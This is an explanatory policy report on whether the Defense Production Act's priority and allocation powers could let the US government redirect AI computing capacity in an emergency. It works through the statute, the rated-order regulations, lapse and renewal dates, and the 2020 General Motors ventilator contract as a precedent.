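# Defense Production Act orders during COVID-19 as a precedent for redirecting AI computing power

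## What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 United States law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, a term that now covers emergency preparedness as well as war. Most of its use is military and attracts little notice, but during the COVID-19 pandemic federal agencies applied it to medical supplies. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Levin (2025) of the Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan analysis, described this contract to a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

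In an emergency involving artificial intelligence, a government might want to redirect some AI compute with similar speed, for instance to defend networks against an AI-driven cyberattack, or to give safety researchers capacity that a company had reserved for its own training runs. AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centers full of accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations those models need. Whether the government could use the Defense Production Act for this, as agencies did for ventilators and masks, depends on what the Act permits and whether it is in force at the time.

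### Seven titles, then three

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Four of its original seven titles are no longer in force. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Title II let the president requisition property, Title IV set price and wage ceilings, Title V dealt with labor disputes, and Title VI dealt with consumer and real estate credit. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that Titles IV and V lapsed on April 30, 1953, and Titles II and VI two months later.

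The end of Title II is the biggest loss for anyone hoping to use the Act on data centers, because the government can no longer use the Act to take ownership of a building or the chips inside. The government also cannot use the Act to cap what cloud companies charge for computing time.

Of the act's three titles still in force, Title I contains the powers to prioritize some orders over others and to allocate scarce resources. It is the one the government could use to redirect existing computing power.

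Title III lets the government help companies expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Congress provided at least $4.4 billion for this from fiscal year 2020 through 2025, compared with about $952 million over the previous ten years. Before most purchases or subsidies, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that federal support is the most practical way to get it. This requirement can be lifted in a national emergency, but new factories still take time to build, so Title III is less useful in a crisis that lasts weeks.

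Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry clause and some secondary powers. One allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate under government sponsorship and gain a defense against antitrust claims. Another lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation or subpoena, and the president has delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce. As a first step, the government could use it to find out who holds or has reserved which AI accelerators.

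### Priority and allocation

Section 101(a) sets out both Title I powers. Under the first, the president may require that contracts or orders he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. To ensure that priority, he may also require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept them. A contract or purchase order with this status is called a priority order, or rated order.

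"Person" includes corporations, and the test is whether a company can perform the contract, so it can be covered even if it has never sold to the government. The regulations set the ratings and the deadlines for acceptance, and they give suppliers some grounds for refusal. Levin notes that the government can also give priority to a contract between two private parties, such as a prime contractor and its subcontractor. The Act's text excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power, which limits its use on AI developers' staff.

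The second half of the sentence lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" by whatever method, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he judges national defense requires. An allocation order does not depend on a purchase. It sets out how whoever controls a resource must reserve, use or distribute it, regardless of the buyer.

If a cloud company had 100,000 accelerators, an agency could use a priority order to contract for 20,000 of them. The company would have to serve that contract ahead of unrated customers if it could not otherwise deliver on time. The government could instead use an allocation order to require the company to reserve 20,000 accelerators for hospitals and power utilities, which would then make their own purchases.

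The three nouns fit computing fairly well. An accelerator is a material, rented processing time is a service and a data center is a facility. This reading is inferred from the words' ordinary meaning. The General Motors contract does little to test it, because a ventilator is a manufactured product of the kind the drafters had in mind in 1950.

Priority orders are routine. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025), a law-firm briefing, cites more than 2.5 million priority-rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 through 2024, as counted by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The government also uses the Act in civilian emergencies. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, for work such as housing construction and electrical repairs.

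### Which orders need extra findings

Section 101(b) adds a restriction, but readers disagree about its scope. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview of a pending reform bill, treats it as a condition of using Title I at all. On that reading, before issuing any order the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

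The statute is narrower than that summary. It requires the findings when the president uses the section "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Those words would be redundant if every order needed the findings, so the better reading is that section 101(b) governs rationing. If the government took only what it needed of a scarce material, civilian buyers would compete for the rest. The second finding covers cases where that competition would do enough damage to justify managing the whole market.

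An order to one manufacturer for 30,000 ventilators does not need the findings, and neither does an order to one cloud company for a block of computing time, because each takes a place in a single supplier's queue. A national scheme to divide new accelerators among civilian buyers would need them. The answer is less clear where a few firms hold most of the supply, because one very large order might control the market in practice, and a displaced customer could argue that the findings were required.

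The volume of rated orders supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. A separate presidential finding for each of 2.5 million orders seems unlikely, but one finding about a material could cover many of them.

A second uncertainty, specific to computing, is whether section 101(b) covers rented computing time. It mentions only "material", while section 101(a) lists materials, services and facilities. A president who rationed accelerators would clearly need to make the findings, but one who rationed rented hours on them could claim to be distributing a service. Opponents would reply that rationing the hours amounts to rationing the chips. A first, urgent order to a single provider probably would not raise this question, so it would not have to wait for the White House to make findings about the whole market.

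### What counts as national defense

Both halves of section 101(a) require a link to national defense. In 1950 the term meant the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense". Congress has since widened the definition several times. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the main additions were emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations in 2009. The current definition also includes military and energy production, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity".

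The 1994 change did the most to open the Act to civilian disasters. The Act now clearly covers pandemics, and it would very likely cover many AI emergencies. An attack by AI systems on the power grid or the banks would involve critical infrastructure and homeland security. A military program that needed computing power would qualify under even the oldest wording. Precautionary action would be harder to justify. Suppose a company's model had behaved alarmingly in testing but had harmed nobody, and the government wanted the company's accelerators for safety work. Officials could call that emergency preparedness, and the phrase "deems necessary or appropriate" gives the president a lot of discretion, but the argument would be weaker than it was for ventilators when hospitals were short of them.

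Critics think the definition is already too broad. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that has let administrations of both parties subsidize favored industries. That complaint is mainly about Title III money, but the same definition applies to Title I. Some members of Congress opposed President Biden's use of the Act for clean energy, while others had pressed President Trump to invoke it faster against COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

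### Which department would control computing

The Act gives its powers to the president, who has delegated most of them. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, divides Title I authority among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Health and Human Services has authority over health resources, which is why that department contracted for ventilators. Energy has all forms of energy, Transportation has civil transportation, Agriculture has food and farm supplies, and Defense has only water. Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities".

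The order has no separate category for computing, so accelerators, cloud services and data centers fall under the Department of Commerce. The electricity that runs them falls under the Department of Energy. Bringing an idle data center into use could therefore require action by both departments.

Title I also requires one of three secretaries to determine in writing that the program it would support is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense does this for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others, including civil defense. In a civilian AI emergency, Homeland Security would approve the program and Commerce would have authority over the computing power.

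This is less cumbersome than it sounds because the rules already exist. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the set of rules that agencies use most often to rate their orders. An agency with an approved program could work within those rules from the first day, but the executive order cannot supply staff who know how to specify a useful order for computing power.

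### Expiry, and what survives a lapse

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and has sometimes been late. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and Congress later covered that gap retroactively. They lapsed again after September 30, 2025. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, in *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs* (2025), dates the law that revived them to November 12, so the second gap lasted about six weeks.

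The renewals since then have been short. The November law extended the powers to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense authorization act, passed in December 2025, extended them to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, in section 2004 of the stopgap funding law H.R. 6500, moves that date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House took up the Senate's text on September 1, and the president signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

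Government funding runs out on the same date. On November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had still not passed another stopgap funding bill, and that one lasting into February or March was the most likely outcome. The last two stopgaps to extend the Act each did so in a dedicated clause, so a new one would need such a clause too, unless Congress renewed the Act in another bill.

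A lapse does not cancel orders already in place, because section 717(c) of the Act protects the "carrying out" of contracts and other obligations that predate the lapse. According to Ramish and colleagues, suppliers must therefore keep filling existing rated orders. They also stay protected from damages claims by customers whose orders they delay, because the liability shield in section 707 never expires. Agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones during a lapse. But an agency that already holds an open-ended rated contract, under which it places individual orders as needs arise, can arguably keep placing rated orders under it.

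An agency that might need AI compute in an emergency would benefit from having a rated contract for cloud services already in place. If the emergency came while Title I had lapsed, the agency would have a reasonable argument for using that contract, but without one it would have no Title I power. AI companies could still choose to pool capacity under government-sponsored voluntary agreements, since the section authorizing those agreements is also exempt from expiry.

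### What H.R. 7688 would change

A longer renewal is pending in H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend the expiring powers until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. As of mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

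The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president could act only where he deems an order "necessary". That is a higher standard on paper, though the word "deems" still leaves the judgment to him. The bill would also amend section 101(b) to require that the powers address a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days.

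The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement, like the existing findings, as a limit on Title I generally. But the bill places the requirement in section 101(b), after the same words about general distribution, so on the narrower reading it would not affect an ordinary priority order for computing time. Even on the broader reading it would be a modest obstacle, because an AI crisis serious enough to justify taking over data center capacity would presumably be serious enough for the president to declare an emergency.

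Other clauses might matter more to an AI company that wanted to resist. The maximum fine in Title I's penalty section would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, still trivial for a large cloud provider. Lawsuits against actions under the Act could go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Agency heads could waive or revise regulations to speed the procurement of "critical technologies" under the priority and allocation powers, which could make it faster to order chips if the term covered accelerators.

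## How a priority order works, from placement to delivery

An order for computing power would normally follow the Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR Part 700). Health and Human Services has a parallel system for medical goods and services, the Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS, 45 CFR Part 101). The two sets of rules share most of their wording, so as written, they would treat an order for accelerators much like an order for masks.

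### What makes an order rated

A rated order must contain a rating, a delivery date, the signature of someone authorized to sign rated orders, and a statement that the supplier has to follow the priority rules. The rating combines a priority level, either DO or DX, with a code for the program the order supports. "DO-A1", for example, is a DO order for military aircraft. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both.

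The delivery date has to be specific. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count, because the supplier needs a deadline to work out which other orders it must move. If an agency already has an open-ended rated contract for cloud services, it saves negotiating time, but each order under that contract still needs its own date and has priority only from the day the supplier receives that order.

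Commerce has delegated the power to rate orders to five agencies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). They are the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, plus the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the rest of the government. Each order must support an approved program. In March 2025, 50 programs were approved, including weapon systems and the national stockpile of medical supplies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Production Act*. In an AI emergency, officials would have to fit the order under an existing program or get a new one approved.

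An agency can also add a rating to an order it has already placed, and the supplier must then give that order preference from the day it receives the change. Health and Human Services did this during COVID-19 with an order for respirator masks. For an agency that already buys from a cloud company, this would probably be the quickest way to get priority.

### How long the supplier has to answer

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. A working day is any day the supplier is open for business, so a company that closes on weekends could take three weeks to answer a DO order.

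For emergency preparedness, the buyer can state a much shorter time limit in the order. The minimum is six hours after receipt if the hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if it is imminent. The definition of a hazard includes "an accidental or man-caused event", which would cover an AI-driven cyberattack. The health rules have the same minimums but add that the limit is usually two working days. Commerce's 2024 amendments did not change these limits, which were already in place when the pandemic began.

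Suppliers can take longer to answer orders for energy. The Energy Department's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), gives them two days when a hazard has occurred. According to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), the president extended authority under the Act to the Interior Department in September 2026, and that department's new energy rule also gives two days for certain emergency orders. An agency that needed both computing time and extra electricity might hear from the cloud company within six hours but wait two days for the power supplier's answer.

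These limits apply only to the supplier's answer. Delivery depends on the date in the order and on what the supplier can physically do.

### When a supplier must or may refuse

Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders. If a supplier cannot meet the requested delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot refuse a rated order because of commitments to unrated or lower-rated orders. But a new order cannot delay accepted orders of equal or higher rating, so a new DO order cannot push back an existing DO or DX order, and a new DX order cannot push back an existing DX order.

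A supplier may also refuse on certain other grounds, as long as it treats all its customers alike. It can refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, a private buyer who makes the same item, or an order that would put it in breach of another order under the Act. It can also refuse an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed", which is the ground that matters most for computing.

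Read literally, this rule would let a carmaker refuse an order for ventilators because it has never sold one. The Act itself covers any company capable of performing the contract, and a carmaker with engineers and idle factories might well qualify. The Commerce rules therefore give companies a ground for refusing orders that the Act does not.

Commerce could close that gap by amending its rules, but overriding the refusal would be faster. The optional grounds for refusing an order apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could direct a particular company to accept. The company might reply that being capable means being able to perform now, without months of retooling. The Act leaves it to the president to find whether a company is capable, so the government has the stronger legal argument. But the company would still gain time, because it could refuse within a six-hour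 deadline and officials would then have to prepare a direction and perhaps defend it.

The health rules are closer to the Act on services. They allow refusal only if the service is "not capable of being performed", though for goods they keep the words "not supplied". The current text dates from February 2024, so it does not show what suppliers could refuse in 2020.

A cloud provider that rents out accelerators would have trouble using this ground, because it already sells the service. An AI developer that uses all its accelerators to train and run its own models could say that it does not rent out computing time. It could also cite the ground for items that a company produces or acquires only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Commerce rules define "item" to include services and facilities.

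If a company has made some sales, the own-use ground doesn't excuse it from accepting rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater. Suppose a developer rented out 5,000 of its 100,000 accelerators last year and has since doubled its fleet. It would arguably have to accept orders for up to 10,000, which is 5% of the larger fleet.

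### A plant with more orders than capacity

A supplier that accepts a rated order has to change its schedule only as far as the delivery date requires. Suppose a plant makes 100 units a week and owes 80 a week to unrated customers. Over three weeks it will make 300 units and owe 240, which leaves 60 spare. If it receives a DO order for 150 units due at the end of the third week, it fills the order with the 60 spare units and 90 promised to unrated customers. Those 90 may include finished units that are ready to ship.

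The plant then receives a DX order for 100 units, due on the same day. It has no spare capacity, so it takes all 100 from the unrated customers, leaving them with 50. The DO buyer still receives its full order because the plant can meet both rated orders.

If the DX order were for 200 units, the unrated customers would get none and the DO buyer would get 100, 50 fewer than it ordered. The plant could not use that shortfall as grounds to refuse the DX order. It would have to tell the DO buyer immediately, explain the delay and give a new delivery date. At 100 units a week, it could deliver the missing 50 midway through the fourth week.

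| Rated orders | Units to DX buyer | Units to DO buyer | Units to unrated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| DO for 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| DO for 150, DX for 100 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| DO for 150, DX for 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The sequence in which orders arrive can change which delivery dates the plant may promise. If it had accepted the DX order for 200 first, it would have had to reject the DO buyer's date and offer one in the fourth week. When two accepted orders with the same rating conflict, the plant gives preference to the one with the earlier delivery date. If the dates are the same, it gives preference to the one it received first.

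The government knows little about how much its orders displace other customers' orders. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) officials told GAO that agencies can generally track the ratings they place but cannot see whether a company had to move unrated orders to comply. In the example, officials would know about the 150 units they ordered but not necessarily about the 90 that other customers lost.

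### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company with a rated order must generally use the same rating to buy what it needs to fill that order. In an example from the Commerce rules, a manufacturer with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must place a DO-A3 order for the semiconductors. The chipmaker then does the same with its own suppliers. In an emergency, the short deadline for answering an order also applies to suppliers down the chain. Companies can leave the rating off purchases below a threshold of at least $125,000 if they can get delivery on time without it.

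A company filling a rated order cannot automatically use the rating to buy production equipment. The rules define production equipment as capital equipment that costs at least $2,500 a unit, should last more than a year, and is used to make materials or provide services. An accelerator that a cloud company buys to serve its customers appears to fit this definition. If so, a cloud company with a rated order for computing time could not use the rating to buy more accelerators unless Commerce or one of the delegated agencies specifically authorized it. Without that authorization, it would have to fill the order with chips it already had or could buy without the rating.

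The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, told GAO that some ratings never reach lower-level suppliers, partly because vendors do not know they have to pass them on. Officials at the Departments of Defense and Health and Human Services reported similar confusion, and both departments have since expanded their training or outreach. Ratings also do not bind foreign suppliers, because Title I applies to companies in the United States.

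A priority rating cannot create more of a scarce input, even when it reaches the right supplier. During COVID-19, more than 10 companies with priority ratings tried to get meltblown fabric, a material used in N95 respirators, at the same time. Agencies began meeting in spring 2020 to discuss how new ratings might affect suppliers. The same problem could arise with accelerators if several agencies rated their orders at once, because each rating would give less of an advantage.

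### When the parties disagree

A supplier that cannot reconcile its rated orders, or a buyer that objects to a delay, can ask the government for "special priorities assistance". Officials can help settle which order goes first, look for another supplier, or check how urgent an order is. Under the health rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must show an urgent need and a reasonable effort to solve the problem alone. Officials may decline to help a buyer who only wants a better price or an edge over competitors. If the parties cannot agree, the department can issue a directive, which normally outranks even DX orders.

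A company that objects to an order can request an adjustment or exception. Under the health rules, it must show that the order causes exceptional hardship that others in its position do not generally suffer, or that the result is contrary to the Act's intent. If officials refuse, the company can appeal to the secretary within 45 business days, or 15 for an emergency order. It must keep complying in the meantime unless the department grants relief in writing. In a crisis that lasted only a few weeks, the government could receive the computing time it ordered before officials resolved the company's objection.

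### Allocation orders

Both sets of rules reserve allocation orders for cases where priority orders cannot meet national defense needs or would disrupt civilian supply severely and for a long time. Before issuing an allocation order, Commerce must prepare a plan that identifies the shortage, the resources and their sources, the amounts for each purpose, the duration and the likely effect on the civilian market. Preparing this plan would take longer than placing a priority order under an approved program.

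An allocation order can take three forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, so the plant in the example might have to keep 30 of its 100 weekly units free. A directive requires or forbids specific actions, such as stopping production of one item or diverting a facility to another purpose. An allotment sets the maximum quantity for a specific use, such as 40 units a week for one industry.

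The government could make a cloud company hold 20,000 accelerators for hospitals and power utilities through a set-aside if those customers planned to place rated orders, but it would need a directive if they planned to place ordinary ones. Both are allocation orders, which the rules require the government to spread equitably among suppliers, and no company should have to give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market". An order that took a fifth of one company's accelerators and none of its competitors' would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Priority orders have no such requirement, so they are better suited to a single provider.

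Both departments' rules also support the narrower reading of section 101(b), because they require that section's findings of scarcity and hardship only for allocation actions that control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market.

The argument that rationing computing time would avoid those findings, because computing time is a service, also looks weaker. According to the health rules, Executive Order 13603 requires departments to make the findings before they control the distribution of "any material (including applicable services)". A Commerce Secretary who rationed computing time would therefore probably have to make them. Only a president might avoid them, by acting directly or changing the executive order.

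Agencies have very little recent experience with allocation. GAO found only one allocation order from fiscal year 2018 through 2024, which the president issued in April 2020 to stop companies from hoarding or exporting scarce medical supplies. Health and Human Services used the order to make two US companies sell the department their imported face masks. FEMA officials called this an anomaly, because the government had previously used allocation orders for raw materials, never for finished products. Allocating computing time would be a bigger departure, because computing time is a service that providers deliver continuously and cannot store.

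### Price, penalties and liability

The buyer pays for a rated order, normally at the supplier's usual price. A supplier may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it doesn't have to charge less or offer better terms either. The ban on higher prices also covers allocation orders. This pricing rule works well for standard goods, and cloud companies publish prices for much of what they rent. It gives less guidance on a product the supplier has never made, such as a carmaker's first ventilator, because there is no comparable order.

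Willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set the fine in 1950. In November 2024, FEMA proposed raising it to $100,000, arguing that the old amount probably no longer deters anyone, and H.R. 7688 now includes that increase. Executives may worry more about prison than about either fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would risk being held in contempt, which is probably a more credible threat to a large AI company than prosecution.

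Section 707, which Ramish and colleagues quote, rules out damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, so the customers who lost 90 units to the DO order could not recover any from the plant. Under the health rules, this protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier therefore has little reason to delay delivery while it challenges the order in court.

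Under this wording, displaced customers could still object if the plant had cut unrated deliveries by 120 units when the order required only 90. They could say that the other 30 had nothing to do with compliance. A company that delayed its customers' orders after an informal call from an official would have a weaker defense, because it might have no "rule, regulation, or order" to point to. Even an AI company willing to help would therefore have good reason to ask for a formal rated order.

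Section 707 does not compensate the displaced customers. A hospital network or a startup that lost its computing time would bear the loss itself unless its contract, its insurance or some other program covered it.

### How often agencies use priority orders

Nearly all of the more than 2.5 million priority ratings from fiscal year 2018 through 2024 were military, according to GAO's breakdown. The Defense Department accounted for about 2.1 million, or 84%. It rates all its procurement contracts, and its figure is a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts it awarded. The Energy Department placed 412,204, all but four for missile programs run by its nuclear weapons agency.

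That leaves 1,536 ratings from Homeland Security, 82 from Health and Human Services, 13 from Commerce and Energy's other four. Together they make up 1,635 ratings, or about one in every 1,500 ratings. Nearly half of Homeland Security's were for disaster recovery.

Defense contractors therefore handle priority orders routinely, but these numbers are much weaker evidence of how companies that have never received one would respond. Most military orders go to suppliers that already make the product and want the business, so the rating may never displace another customer's order. Health and Human Services placed only 82 ratings in seven years that included a pandemic, but those orders are closer to what an AI emergency would require, because some went to companies with little experience with the system or the product.

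## Ventilators: the orders to General Motors and other makers

Before the pandemic, General Motors did not make ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe. By the end of August 2020, it had delivered 30,000 of them to the national stockpile. President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against the company in March, but GM already had a partner, a factory and commitments for its parts before he signed anything. That makes the case much weaker evidence that the government can order a manufacturer into a new business within months.

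### From the partnership to the last delivery

According to WardsAuto, the project began on March 17, when GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, spoke to Stop the Spread, a campaign by business leaders. Its representatives suggested that GM work with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. The two companies announced their partnership on March 20.

A week later, Trump signed a presidential memorandum, *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company*, telling the health secretary to use every power the Act provides to make GM accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. The memorandum left the number of ventilators to the secretary and set no price or delivery date, so GM could not fill the order until the department wrote a contract.

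The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* dates the $489.4 million contract with General Motors to April 8, 12 days after the president's order. The contract required 30,000 ventilators, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by August. GM had delivered the first 10 by mid-April, according to *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. General Motors (2020) announced that it delivered the last ventilator on August 31.

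| Date in 2020 | Step | Days from the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | GM and Ventec announce their partnership | 7 before |
| March 27 | Trump signs the memorandum | 0 |
| April 8 | Health and Human Services announces the contract | 12 |
| Mid-April | First 10 ventilators delivered | About 20 |
| June 1 | Deadline for 6,132 ventilators | 66 |
| August 31 | 30,000th ventilator delivered | 157 |

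GM gave the total time as 154 days, which counts from March 30. It was 145 days from the contract.

The memorandum also recites that the president had found that ventilators and other medical resources met the criteria in section 101(b). The recital does not show whether an order to a single company needs those findings, since Trump had already made them for medical resources in general and could easily repeat them.

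The price was about $16,300 per ventilator. That was about 3% less than the $16,800 a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs for Ventec's machines a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*. But the machines may not have been identical, because GM built a version called the V+Pro, and at least one supplier received orders for only 20 of the 26 parts it normally made for Ventec. GAO lists the contract at $476.1 million, or about $15,900 per ventilator, and dates it to May 4, though it could not verify all the award dates in its table.

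### How a car-parts plant came to make ventilators

GM chose a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, that normally made electrical components for cars. It was idle because of the pandemic and already had the kind of clean room that medical devices need, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. Roll Call's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act* reports that on March 27 Trump tweeted that GM should open a different plant, in Lordstown, Ohio, which the company had sold in 2019.

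Ventec supplied the design and would sell the machines, while GM would assemble them as a contract manufacturer. On March 25, two days before the memorandum, crews began preparing the Kokomo building and Ventec sent five people to Indiana to explain the ventilator to the GM staff who would oversee production. The plan called for about 1,000 workers. GM asked for volunteers from its Kokomo and Marion workforces and hired temporary employees to fill the remaining jobs, WardsAuto reported.

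Parts were the bottleneck, because Ventec's ventilator has more than 700 and does not work if one is missing. *The ‘incredibly challenging’ ventilator effort by Ventec, GM* (Baker, 2020) reports that the project nearly ended during the companies' first conference call because one component came from a factory in a quarantined part of India. GM sent people there that night to help reopen the factory. The factory's suppliers of raw materials were also closed, so the companies had to get them running too. A priority rating would not have helped with a foreign supplier.

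The American parts were easier to find. A molding company near Seattle made the chassis, into which 48 other parts fit, and could produce enough by working seven days a week instead of five. It also skipped the usual glossy paint, which saved weeks. GM and Ventec placed a $4 million order with the company and promised to pay no matter what happened.

GM's purchasing staff turned to the company's own suppliers for much of the rest. They sent Tompkins Products, a Detroit car-parts firm, blueprints for 40 metal parts and asked which ones it could start making within a week. Tompkins got a contract for three, according to Thomasnet's *GM Hustles to Pump Out Ventilators to Fight Coronavirus*. By March 22 GM had suppliers for 95% of the parts and was looking for the remaining 37, as Axios' *Trump's coronavirus pressure on GM seems to be working* (2020) reported. Baker writes that the companies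 had secured all of them by March 24, three days before the memorandum.

Production still rose slowly. Ventec had been making 200 to 250 ventilators a month, and GM planned to reach 10,000 a month at Kokomo. But GM expected to ship only a little over 600 in April and almost half the order by the end of June, according to MotorwayAmerica's *First GM-Ventec critical care ventilators ready for delivery*. A government order could not eliminate the time needed to train workers on a new product and assembly process.

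### What the GM order added

By March 24 GM and Ventec had a factory and parts but no buyer. On March 23 the government had asked manufacturers to provide quantities and prices within 24 hours, and the next day it sent the two companies more questions. The companies expected the White House to announce a deal on March 25, but officials called off the announcement.

Accounts differ on why. *After Considering $1 Billion Price Tag for Ventilators* (2020), a New York Times story, reported that FEMA wanted more time to decide whether the cost was prohibitive. The estimate was more than $1 billion, including several hundred million dollars due upfront to retool the Kokomo plant. A person familiar with the talks told ABC News that the administration was unhappy with how long GM would need to reach full production. Trump's explanation, quoted in The Washington Times (2020), was that 40,000 ventilators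 had "all of a sudden" become 6,000, at a higher price.

Ventec disputed this, telling the Associated Press that it had changed its quantities and prices only because agencies asked for a range of both (Krisher, 2020, *How GM’s ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days*). GM was not negotiating the price, because Ventec led the talks. Ventec's chief executive said price negotiations could not begin until the government decided how many ventilators it wanted.

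Much of the evidence suggests that the order did little to speed up production. A few hours before Trump signed the memorandum, GM had announced that it would build the ventilators at Kokomo. People familiar with the companies' plans told The New York Times that the companies would go ahead even if the federal government bought nothing, because other customers would. Both companies said the Act did not change what they were doing. According to Maryland Matters' *Trump Reluctantly Invoked an Obscure Wartime Power. Here’s What It Means*, White House officials acknowledged to CNN that the timeline would not shift much, because GM still had to reconfigure its factory.

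GM and Ventec had an interest in saying they needed no push. Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who coordinated use of the Act, said GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing to the investment. A company that says it will proceed without a federal contract might also make fewer machines and risk less money than it would with one. Ventec did need government money to pay parts suppliers and expand its own plant.

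The memorandum may have had more effect on the government than on GM. Until late on March 29, two days after Trump signed it, the companies did not know how many ventilators the government would buy, but by the next day they were working that out with the government. FEMA officials told GAO that ventilators had skipped the usual review of requests to use the Act because the president approved them directly by memorandum. So the memorandum probably ended some of the delay in Washington. The $2 trillion stimulus law that Trump signed the same day he signed the memorandum may also have helped, since Health and Human Services later used money from it to buy supplies for the stockpile.

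It is harder to argue that the order won the government a better price. Roll Call described the earlier proposal as $1 billion for up to 80,000 ventilators, or about $12,500 each. The final contract cost about $3,800 more per machine. The two prices are not fully comparable, because retooling a factory adds more to the price of each machine when the order is smaller, and the configurations may have differed. Still, the government seems to have spent less mainly because it bought fewer ventilators.

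Alex Azar, the health secretary, made a different case for the Act. He said that rating the contract would help GM get supplies and would route the finished ventilators to the stockpile, according to The Hill's *GM to produce 30,000 ventilators under $500M Defense Production Act contract*. GM already had commitments for its parts by then, but several manufacturers were expanding at once, and a supplier short of capacity might still have favored another customer. The rating gave GM some protection against that within the United States. Azar's case would be stronger with an example of a supplier that delivered earlier because of the rating.

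The order may also have put pressure on other companies. In a March 22 interview reported by Michigan Public (2020), FEMA's administrator, Pete Gaynor, had described the unused Act as "leverage". On March 27 Trump also tweeted that Ford should "get going on ventilators", and three days later Ford and General Electric announced a plan to make 50,000. But Ford was already helping General Electric increase production before the tweets. And a person familiar with Stop the Spread told The New York Times that several executives who had been willing to help backed away because they feared that Trump would attack them as he had attacked Barra.

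The order probably saved some days of bargaining and made GM's parts supply more secure, but GM would almost certainly have made ventilators without it. The order also did not test how a company behaves when it has to put off paying customers, because the Kokomo plant and GM's car factories were idle and the ventilators displaced little or nothing there. A cloud company whose accelerators were all in use would have much more reason to resist such an order.

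### The April 2 memorandum on parts

On April 2, the same day as his memorandum on the mask maker 3M, Trump signed another to help ventilator makers get parts. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding the Purchase of Ventilators* directed the health secretary to "facilitate the supply of materials" to six companies that already made medical equipment: General Electric, Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed, Philips and Vyaire. Unlike the GM memorandum, it did not direct the secretary to make the companies accept contracts.

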